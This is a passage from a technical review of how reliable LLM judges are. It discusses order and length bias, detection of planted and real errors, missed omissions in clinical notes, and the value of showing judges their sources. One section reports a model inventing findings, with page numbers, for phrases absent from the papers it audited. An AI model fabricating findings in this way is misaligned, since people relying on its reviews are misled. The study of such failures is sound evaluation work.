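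Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts least often, but its verdicts were only slightly better than chance and less accurate than those of five of the other judges. A developer who chose a judge by its swap rate alone would still pick it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 72% of the pairs it judged consistently, but there were only 100 of these, and they were probably the easier ones.

### Swapping short answers

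Swap rates are often lower on short answers. Among 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% from JudgeBench, a harder test. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 48.9% of the medical reviews and 78.7% of the creative texts. But these sets differ in more than length, and the medical reviews have a lower swap rate than the creative texts even though they are longer.

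Order bias may depend more on the quality gap between the answers than on their length. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, and found that the quality gap strongly influenced order bias, while the length of the prompt's parts had only a weak influence. If this also holds for texts of thousands of tokens, the high rates on LongJudgeBench mostly reflect the similar quality of the texts being compared.

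Some strong judges are more stable on harder items. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts about 40% less often on JudgeBench than on the easier MT-Bench.

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still have a strong order bias, as Qwen 3 8B did in Norman and colleagues' study. But some of the study's bias figures may include ties. A judge with no order bias that calls 10% of pairs ties will pick each position 45% of the time, 5 points from an even split. Llama 3.3 70B was 5.7 points away. Without ties, a gap that large would require contradictory verdicts on at least 11.4% of pairs, but Llama's verdict changed on only 7.7%. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, and ties would have to make up 38% of its verdicts to explain that, so it probably has a real order bias.

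Judges did better in a test with identical answers. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed them to call a tie. Their net preference for one position was at most 4 percentage points. But identical answers are easy to recognize as equal, so this is weak evidence about how judges treat answers that are merely close in quality.

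### The answer next to the source

Whether a judge favors the first or second summary can depend on where the source article is placed. Zarei and colleagues had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, giving 1,200 pairs of summaries. Four judges compared each pair in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with the article after. The judges contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs.

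When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. The judge favored the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

So a developer can't assume that order bias measured with one prompt layout will be the same with another. In the charity's prompt, the answer next to the twenty reports might have an advantage. But Zarei and colleagues used single news articles, and the effect may differ with 40,000 tokens of sources.

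### Judging both orders

Suppose the charity's developer compares answers from two models, A and B, to 100 questions. On 60 questions one answer is clearly better, and the judge picks it in either order. A wins 36 of these and B wins 24. On the other 40, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| Order | A's share of wins |
|---|---:|
| A always first | 76% |
| B always first | 36% |
| Both orders, averaged | 56% |

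Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it turns the 40 close pairs into ties. If A's answer was better in 30 of them, its true share is 66%, and more swapping would not reveal this. Running both orders also doubles the input for 100 questions from 4.45 million to 8.9 million tokens, at 44,500 tokens per prompt. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, that raises the input cost from about $45 to $89.

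The developer could instead judge each pair once, in random order, which takes less compute. A's expected share is still 56%, but chance will often move the measured share by 3 points or more. The developer also can't tell which 40 verdicts are arbitrary, which matters if the verdicts will be used to train another model.

When a judge's two verdicts on the same pair of answers contradict each other, the first is less likely to be correct. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the first verdicts of four judges matched the correct answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs they judged consistently, but on only 47% to 51% of the others. The paper also trains a simple classifier to predict a contradiction from the judge's internal activations after one run. A developer could then do the second run only for pairs where a contradiction seems likely, but this requires access to the model's internals.

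Soumik tested the rule of calling a tie whenever the judge gives different verdicts in the two orders. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters by 4.7 points. Part of the gain may arise because the human labels also include ties.

Judges can also declare ties themselves, but this didn't reliably help in Zarei and colleagues' experiments. When judges gave an overall preference, adding an "equal" option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "equal", yet when the article came first, its disagreement between the two orders rose from 53% to 70%.

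The option to call a tie worked better when judges assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis before choosing. Adding both the option and the analysis to criterion-by-criterion judging cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judges then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called most of the rest ties. Median disagreement was still 43% for informativeness, compared with 4% for fluency. The informativeness result is discouraging for long reports, where much of a judge's work is comparing what each report covers.

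Listwise judging has many more possible orders (120 for five answers), so researchers can only sample them. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined verdicts from seven orders. GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking the most factual answer rose from 86.0% to 91.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Some of the gain may come from combining seven verdicts rather than from varying the order.

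### Moving the source documents

Wan and colleagues tested the source-position effect in 2024. Their eight datasets contain 1,020 summaries with human labels, and the sources include news articles, meetings, government reports, stories and scientific papers. Five of the datasets have several documents or sections per summary. For these, they ranked the documents by similarity to the summary and put the most similar at the start, in the middle or at the end. GPT-4o judged the same summaries each time, and the table gives its balanced accuracy.

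| Dataset | Summaries | Original order | Start | Middle | End | Largest shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ArXiv | 146 | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% | 2.5 |
| ChemSumm | 90 | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% | 6.0 |
| PubMed | 40 | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 5.4 |
| MultiNews | 90 | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 7.8 |
| DiverseSumm | 377 | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% | 2.4 |
| Average | | 62.1% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% | |

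Wan and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that GPT-4o neglects the middle of its input. Average accuracy was lowest when the relevant documents were in the middle, but only by about 1.5 points, and on PubMed it was higher with them in the middle than at the start. The largest change was a 7.8-point improvement on a dataset with only 90 summaries. Three of the datasets consist of sections of scientific papers, so reordering the sections also breaks the flow of the text and may make it harder to follow. DiverseSumm, the largest dataset, doesn't have this problem, and accuracy on it changed by at most 2.4 points.

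Accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts. If a new order corrects ten verdicts and makes ten others wrong, accuracy may stay the same. Counting changed verdicts would reveal this without human labels.

The closest newer test is a fact-checking study, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026), which asked five open models whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. It placed the evidence at 11 depths in prompts of four lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. For each position, the table gives three models' accuracy on claims from the FEVEROUS dataset at the prompt length where accuracy was lowest.

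| Model | No evidence | Start | 10% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 69% | 52% | 52% | 51% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 83% | 81% | 71% | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 80% | 74% | 76% | 77% | 70% |

Qwen2.5-7B did no better with evidence a tenth of the way into the prompt than with evidence in the middle, and it did worse than with no evidence at all. Bernardelle and colleagues report that accuracy is generally highest when the evidence is at either end of the prompt. Qwen3-32B is an exception here because its accuracy was lowest with evidence at the end, but it was the steadiest model overall.

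These position effects are much larger than those Wan and colleagues found, and they appear in shorter prompts than the charity would use. The charity's other reports would be harder to ignore than text about llamas. Frontier models may do better, though, and these models only had to separate supported claims from refuted ones, with no "not mentioned" option.

The effect of order may also depend on the number of documents. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) tests models that judge whether documents are relevant to a query. Shuffling the same documents changed the verdicts, and the paper attributes 16% of this variability to order for batches of two documents and 36% for batches of ten.

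### Judging one document at a time

Document order can't affect a judge that is given only one document per prompt, so Wan and colleagues recommend running a separate check for each document and keeping the highest result. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 63.3% with this method, compared with 64.1% when all the documents were in one prompt.

Requiring support from every document, instead of taking the maximum, lowered the average to 57.8%, and averaging over the documents gave 59.9%. A sentence about one city needs support only from the report on that city, so the other nineteen reports shouldn't lower its score.

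But the maximum, like citation checks, raises false alarms on claims that combine documents, such as a comparison of two cities, and misses conflicts between reports.

False passes also accumulate with the number of documents. If the judge wrongly finds support for a made-up claim in 1% of its checks, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty reports appears to support it is

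1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

The number of tokens needed depends on how finely the developer splits the task. Checking the charity's whole answer against each report takes twenty prompts of about 4,500 tokens, or 90,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as the single long prompt. Checking each of the answer's 80 claims against each report takes 1,600 prompts and about 4 million tokens. A compromise is to check the answer against each report first, then give the judge all the sources for any claims that fail. This lets the judge accept claims that are supported only by combining reports, but it still misses contradictions.

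### Making an answer longer

Padding is a less clean test than swapping the order of answers, because a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter of two answers with the same content. In an early version of the test, Zheng and colleagues (2023) padded 23 answers with repetitive lists. Every judge they tested sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

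Padding can easily mislead small judges. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to lengthen the worse answer in each pair from RewardBench. The average length of these answers roughly doubled, from 183 to 375 tokens for one judge and from 210 to 426 for the other. The Llama judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and the Mistral judge's from 34.7% to 65.7%. When the researchers cut the padded answers back to about their original length, both error rates fell slightly below their original levels. The added text therefore caused the additional errors, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its length from that of its content.

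Larger judges differ in how they respond to length. Soumik expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, in a way that should not have made a judge prefer either version. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
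| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs, which could easily be chance, but the two largest scores are unlikely to be. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of 25 pairs. So even the judges that didn't prefer padding chose longer answers when the extra length was useful.

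Norman and colleagues seem to have found almost the opposite. On MT-Bench, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges with the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test. A correlation can't separate length from quality, since a judge may reward useful detail in some pairs and padding in others. Norman and colleagues also warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared, because they used one set of instructions, switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and measured the correlation only on short answers.

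Zarei and colleagues found a much higher correlation, about 0.25, when judges compared summaries of uncontrolled length. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons that had a winner, though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary won only 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more of the article's facts.

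Formatting can matter more than length. Soumik also gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges favored markdown by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

None of these padding tests used reports of 10,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues' chemistry case suggests that broad but irrelevant coverage can raise a judge's score, but nobody had added that material to an otherwise identical report. A researcher could test this by inserting several pages of accurate but unrequested background into a report and checking whether the score rises.

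## Experiments that plant errors or remove facts

Padding leaves the facts in an answer unchanged. If researchers insert a false statement instead, they know exactly what is wrong with the text and where. For example, a researcher could change "deaths fell from 48 to 36" to "deaths fell from 48 to 26" in the charity's answer. The judge reads the altered copy and the original, its clean twin, in separate prompts. The researcher then counts how often the judge flags altered copies (catches) and clean twins (false alarms).

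Both counts matter, as with balanced accuracy, because a judge that flags 60 of 100 altered answers and 58 of their unaltered twins is barely reacting to the faults. A stricter test gives credit only if the judge names the planted fault. Without that requirement, a judge can get credit for rejecting a faulty answer because of a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation for 200-claim answers.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists faults of this kind for research papers. One changes the speed-up in the introduction to 2.5× but leaves it at 2.25× in the results. Another changes a statement that the training and test data don't overlap to say that they are the same.

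Planted errors may differ from natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests review systems on 100 planted errors, points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Its results therefore can't be weighted to predict how many natural errors the systems would catch.

The share of planted faults that a judge catches depends as much on the faults as on the judge, and researchers choose how hard the faults are to find. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models caught nearly all the easy faults in legal citations but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions. *FLAWS* (2025) uses errors chosen to be challenging, and GPT-5 identified 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper.

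### Contradictions in long documents

For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), experts planted contradictions in long technical documents. They might change a total so that it no longer matched the numbers above it, or change a reference so that it pointed to the wrong figure. The test, called FIND, has 500 documents with a median length of 35,000 tokens, and a quarter of them have about 78,000 or more. The model reads a whole document and lists every inconsistency it can find.

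GPT-5 found 64% of the planted contradictions, the best result in the original study. Kensho, the research team's company, later tested newer models and reported in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) that GPT-5.5 found 76%.

| Document type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labor statistics reports | 88% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
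| Reports on planned debt sales | 71% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Companies' quarterly filings | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| Bond disclosures | 40% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| Non-fiction books | 45% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| Average | 61% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

Models did worse on longer documents, but length may not fully explain this because the documents also differed in type, such as bond disclosures and statistics reports. Models also had trouble with contradictions late in a document. This is a source-position effect, but the U-shaped curve described earlier would predict more trouble in the middle.

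GPT-5 also flagged many passages that the experts had not altered. Financial experts reviewed a selection of these flags and judged more than half to be genuine inconsistencies in the original documents. For research papers, the research team judged about 70% of such flags to be genuine, or about three per paper. This implies about four flags per paper, of which about one was wrong or debatable. Seeing the model's claim first may have influenced the reviewers, but a contradiction between two passages is easier to check than an overall score.

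This complicates the count of false alarms, because an unedited document may already contain errors. Counting every flag on the original text as a false alarm would have penalized GPT-5 for finding mistakes that the documents' writers had missed.

### Real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses real errors instead of planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors acknowledged and that led to corrections or retractions. The papers average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, at 21.1%, with a precision of 6.1%.

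Differences between models don't explain the gap between SPOT and FIND. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61% of the contradictions in FIND but only 10.1% of the errors in SPOT, even though SPOT's papers are much shorter.

Part of the difference comes from the kinds of error. A judge can find a contradiction in FIND by comparing passages, but many of SPOT's errors are in mathematical proofs, where the judge has to understand the argument. Another 27 are duplicated figures, and o3 found none of them in four attempts. When Son and colleagues gave models only the text and tested them on 48 errors that don't depend on figures, o3's recall was still only 25.7%. Natural errors may also be harder to find because the papers' authors had already missed them. For the charity, FIND is the closer test of whether a judge can tell that an answer contradicts itself, while SPOT is more relevant to checking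 technical arguments.

The 6.1% figure probably understates o3's precision, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match a known error as false. o3 raised roughly three or four flags per paper. Their case studies suggested that additional genuine errors were rare, but the results from FIND give reason to doubt this.

A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8%. If every error had an 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found 56%, so some errors must be much harder for o3 to find than others.

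*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) later reported better results on part of SPOT, using 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single call. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones. Each checker concentrates on one segment but can see the whole paper. A final step combines the reports and searches the web for signs of invented claims. Domhan and Zhu found a similar benefit from asking about one sentence at a time while showing the full document.

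Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all kinds of error and comes from a stricter grader. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% of errors in at least one of four runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training, since the papers date from 2024 or later. The comparison between the single call and the tool is more reliable because both were tested with the same model on the same errors.

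They do not report false alarms on these papers. In a survey of authors who used an earlier version of the tool before submitting to two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. A tool that finds nearly every error may therefore still produce many false alarms.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counts false flags on 15 unaltered papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags, and a panel judged 12 of them (9%) clearly false. A more structured prompt reduced the clearly false flags to nine, but the total fell to 69, so the false share rose to 13%. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 raised about nine flags per machine-learning paper, so a rule that rejects a paper for any flag would probably have rejected nearly all of them.

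### Missing facts in clinical notes

So far, most of the planted faults have been wrong statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares such faults with missing facts in notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. A judge reads the transcript and the note and decides whether the note has a problem.

Making the clean twins was difficult because existing notes contained errors. The researchers audited 98 notes written by clinicians for existing datasets and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and altered one fact at a time. Removing a fact completely was also hard because the same fact could appear in several places. A diagnosis, for example, might be in both the assessment and the treatment plan.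 Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by other models.

The main test had 202 notes with an added or altered fact, 293 with a missing fact and 112 clean counterparts. The table gives the share of notes that each of three judges flagged. The first judge gave a yes/no verdict, and the other two scored the notes from 0 to 10, with 7 or below counting as a flag.

| Judge | Added or altered fact | Missing fact | Clean twin |
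|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT model, told to check support only | 84.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT model, told to check support and completeness | 58.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to check support and completeness | 90.9% | 19.9% | 2.1% |

The first judge was not asked to look for omissions, so its low rate on them is unsurprising. The second was asked to, but it flagged notes with a missing fact no more often than clean ones. With a yes/no version of the second prompt, the judge flagged 40.3% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 31.8% of the clean versions of those notes.

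Fox and colleagues also measured how often a judge scored a faulty note below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.50. Eight versions of the GPT judge achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Because the scores barely distinguished complete notes from incomplete ones, a lower threshold for flagging notes would not have solved the problem.

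The two sets of faults came from different rounds of construction, which could explain a little of the gap. But the gap also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of correct answers. They caught 71% to 86% of the errors when researchers added two wrong items to a list, but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing items when researchers removed two correct ones. The largest model restored more of the missing items than the others, but it also suggested many wrong ones.

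### Why a missing fact is hard to find

A false statement shows the judge what to check. If a note says that the patient takes amitriptyline, the judge can look for that drug in the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in it prompts the judge to look for allergies, so the judge has to go through the transcript, decide which facts matter, and search the note for each one.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, link this to attention, because a model can attend only to tokens in its input and missing text has no tokens there. They gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, even though the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens.

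Three models scored at least 86% at finding inserted lines, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised their scores by 35.7% on average. This fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, since a visible marker would make the task easier whatever the cause. Developers can't use placeholders to fix the problem, because someone would already have to know where the gaps are.

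Deciding which omissions matter is also hard. A wrong dose is an error in any note, but even a good note leaves out much of the conversation. Fox and colleagues found that two frontier models grading the importance of facts without a rubric had a kappa of only 0.18 for agreement. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, but that comparison used different models and a different set of facts. For the charity's answer, a developer would likewise have to decide whether omitting a city's second-most-important measure is a fault.

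### Listing the facts first

The methods that worked best at finding omissions checked the note for specific facts, one by one. In one method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and a program flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This method flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of matching clean notes.

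An automatic prompt optimizer produced a single prompt that follows a similar procedure. With a larger reasoning budget and a majority vote over three runs, this prompt caught 36.9% of the faulty notes and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 61% for the multi-step method and about 50% for the GPT judge in the second row of the table. The multi-step method costs about 45 cents per note, roughly ten times as much as the single prompt. However, it identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score.

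On a smaller set of held-out notes, an ordinary judge's paired score for missing facts was 0.57. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised the score only to 0.63, while also requiring a separate verdict on each listed fact raised it to 0.79. More reasoning without a list raised the score from 0.57 to 0.67, so extra computing accounts for only part of the improvement.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of this information. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average flagged 7.6% of the faulty notes, while the rule about critical facts flagged 20.6%.

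Checking for missing facts doesn't replace checking for false ones. The multi-step method flagged only three of 20 notes with an added or altered fact, since an invented statement doesn't remove any fact. It also flagged none of the 57 notes in which the removed fact still appeared elsewhere. Those omissions may be less harmful, although a doctor who reads only the relevant section could still miss the fact.

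#### Comparison with physicians

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the multi-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. The physician sided with the multi-step method every time. But the physician co-wrote the study, and the notes were chosen because the judges disagreed, so this result is weak evidence of overall accuracy.

Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on the full set. They cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. In another study, clinicians who could see the source found 50.4% of omissions. These figures suggest that people also miss many omissions, but may not be much worse at finding them than at finding false statements. Because the texts and tasks were different, the figures can't show whether the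 best judge is better or worse than a physician.

#### Notes from working products

The planted omissions were easier to count than natural ones, but the false-alarm rates measured with them did not hold for real notes. The researchers ran the judges on 87 notes from commercial products that each had a verified omission, and on 174 in which an earlier review had found no fault.

| Method | Planted omissions caught | Clean twins flagged | Real notes with omissions flagged | Other real notes flagged |
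|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Multi-step method | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes often lack several facts, which gives a judge more chances to flag each note. The 174 other notes may contain omissions that the earlier review missed, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the others. A developer would therefore need labeled notes from the system being judged to choose a threshold.

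### Invented findings

A judge may also report a fault in text that doesn't exist. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) planted a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in each of 150 papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find these faults in 60 of the papers.

| Test | Papers | Planted faults | Found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
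| Batches of three and seven papers | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of eight papers | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large-batch test, the model reported phrases that appeared in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers for them. These invented phrases resembled the planted ones, which suggests that the model produced the kind of finding the request implied.

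The collapse is weak evidence that long inputs overload judges. The study used one model and ran each test once. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may never have received much of the text. Overload is even less convincing as an explanation because the model found 15 of 21 faults in the batch of seven papers, and one more paper per batch would be unlikely to cut its success rate to 2.8%. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate overload from failed retrieval. They propose keeping the batch size fixed and comparing papers pasted into the prompt with papers the model has to fetch.

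A program can easily catch invented quotations by searching the source for each phrase the judge quotes. This search would have rejected "telepathic squirrel". But it can't show whether a genuine quotation contains an error, and it can't detect a missing fact, because there is no phrase to search for.

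## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

A judge can't detect that a clinical note omits an allergy unless it has the transcript. Many judges receive only the user's request and the candidate answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. Developers have a reason to leave out the sources, since these make up 94% of the charity's prompt. Researchers have measured how much worse judges perform without the sources by giving a judge the same answers with different supporting material.

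### What an answer alone cannot reveal

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked what it typically costs to add a story to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that it couldn't work out a cost from them. One passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and cited the price range.

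A better judge could not have solved this from the reply alone. If the passages had contained no prices, the same reply would have been correct. The judge reads identical text in both cases, so it flags the reply with the same probability, r. It is right with probability 1 − r if the passages contain no price and with probability r if they do. Its balanced accuracy on this reply is therefore

((1 − r) + r) / 2 = 50%

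whatever the value of r. Information theory has a general version of this result, the data-processing inequality: processing a text cannot add information about something else that the text itself lacks.

A judge without the sources can still score above 50% over many different answers, because some answers contradict themselves or well-known facts. It might also be able to estimate what building work usually costs, but that wouldn't show whether these three passages gave a price.

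### How much the source helps

Kumar and his coauthors, all at the company Hosho, ran experiments on seven public datasets. The most reliable result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Showing the judges the document raised the balanced accuracies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 56.5–58.7% to 77.5–79.5%. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but the two scored similarly both with and without the document.

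Showing Gemini the document cut its false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%. The published figures imply that it also raised the share of unsupported claims caught from about 58% to 74%. The gain was much smaller on summaries from HaluEval, another dataset, where balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use sources that long. But HaluEval's summaries are of ordinary news articles, and on FRANK, another set of news summaries, showing the judge the article raised balanced accuracy by 20 points.

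Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 specific predictions. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The study was motivated by control theory, but most of the numerical predictions they drew from it failed. The predicted benefit of showing judges the source held up better.

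### A tenth of the source

The same study also tested whether a judge needs the whole source. For 166 RAGTruth answers, 133 of which contained errors, the researchers selected the three source sentences closest to each claim. The selected sentences made up 11% of the source.

| What the judge received | Marked errors found | False alarms per sound answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
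| Three closest sentences per claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Full source without those sentences | 87.0% | Almost three times as many |
| Full source with numbered sentences, citation required | 92.2% | 2.88 |

Given only the excerpt of relevant sentences, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. It still kept 94% when those sentences were removed from the source, so recall is a poor measure of which passages it needed. The judge flags claims it finds no support for, which catches errors whether or not it has the right passage. False alarms are a better measure, since they rose by only 11% with the excerpt but nearly tripled without the relevant sentences. The 11% rise could be chance because the test had just 33 sound answers.

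The recall figures also depend on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger RAGTruth sample, showing the judge the source raised recall measured this way from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule that counted an error as found only if the judge quoted the marked words, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that it included most of the marked words.

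None of these sources were long. *LettuceDetect* (2025) found that RAGTruth's examples average 801 tokens, with a maximum of 2,632. An 11% excerpt of a typical example would therefore be under 100 tokens, and a judge could easily have read the other 700. The experiment shows that a well-chosen excerpt can be enough, but not that an excerpt would work better than the full text when the source is 40,000 tokens of reports.

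Kumar and colleagues also mixed the right source with irrelevant documents. Recall fell from 92.3% to 90.3% with two, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. Even with ten, the prompt would have been only about 9,000 tokens if the documents were of typical length. The charity's reports would probably be more distracting, because they all cover the same subject.

Giving the judge the wrong source caused more false alarms than giving it no source. Gemini raised 7.5 false alarms per sound answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question. A retrieval step that returns the wrong passages could therefore be worse than no retrieval.

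### A reference answer beside the source

Developers often have a reference answer and may want to use it instead of a long source. Kumar and colleagues tested this substitution on 632 sentences from FRANK's news summaries, with human-written summaries as references. The 95% in the table is calculated from the other figures.

| What the judge received with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
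|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Adding the reference summary removed about three-quarters of the gain from showing the judge the article. A reference summary includes only some of the article's facts, so a correct sentence about another fact can look unsupported. For example, if the charity's expert wrote about a city's speed cameras and the candidate answer correctly mentioned its new bike lanes, the judge might flag the bike lanes even though a report describes them. Two repeats gave nearly the same results, but all three runs used the same summaries and judge.

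References helped when each question had one correct answer. On HaluEval's questions, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with neither the source nor a reference, 85.2% with the source, and 91.9% with the reference. Part of this advantage is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference. In LongJudgeBench, references likewise helped mainly with problems that had a known final answer.

Subramanian found a similar split among fixed-option decision models. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the 14 models scored between 67% and 85% without references. With a reference answer from GPT-5.6, 11 of them scored between 90% and 93%. But on the more varied tasks of RewardBench 2, the reference method lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4% and d1-ultra's from 86.7% to 79.1%, while weaker models such as Kev-4B improved. The reference method also changes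 the models' task from choosing the best answer to judging whether each answer agrees with the reference.

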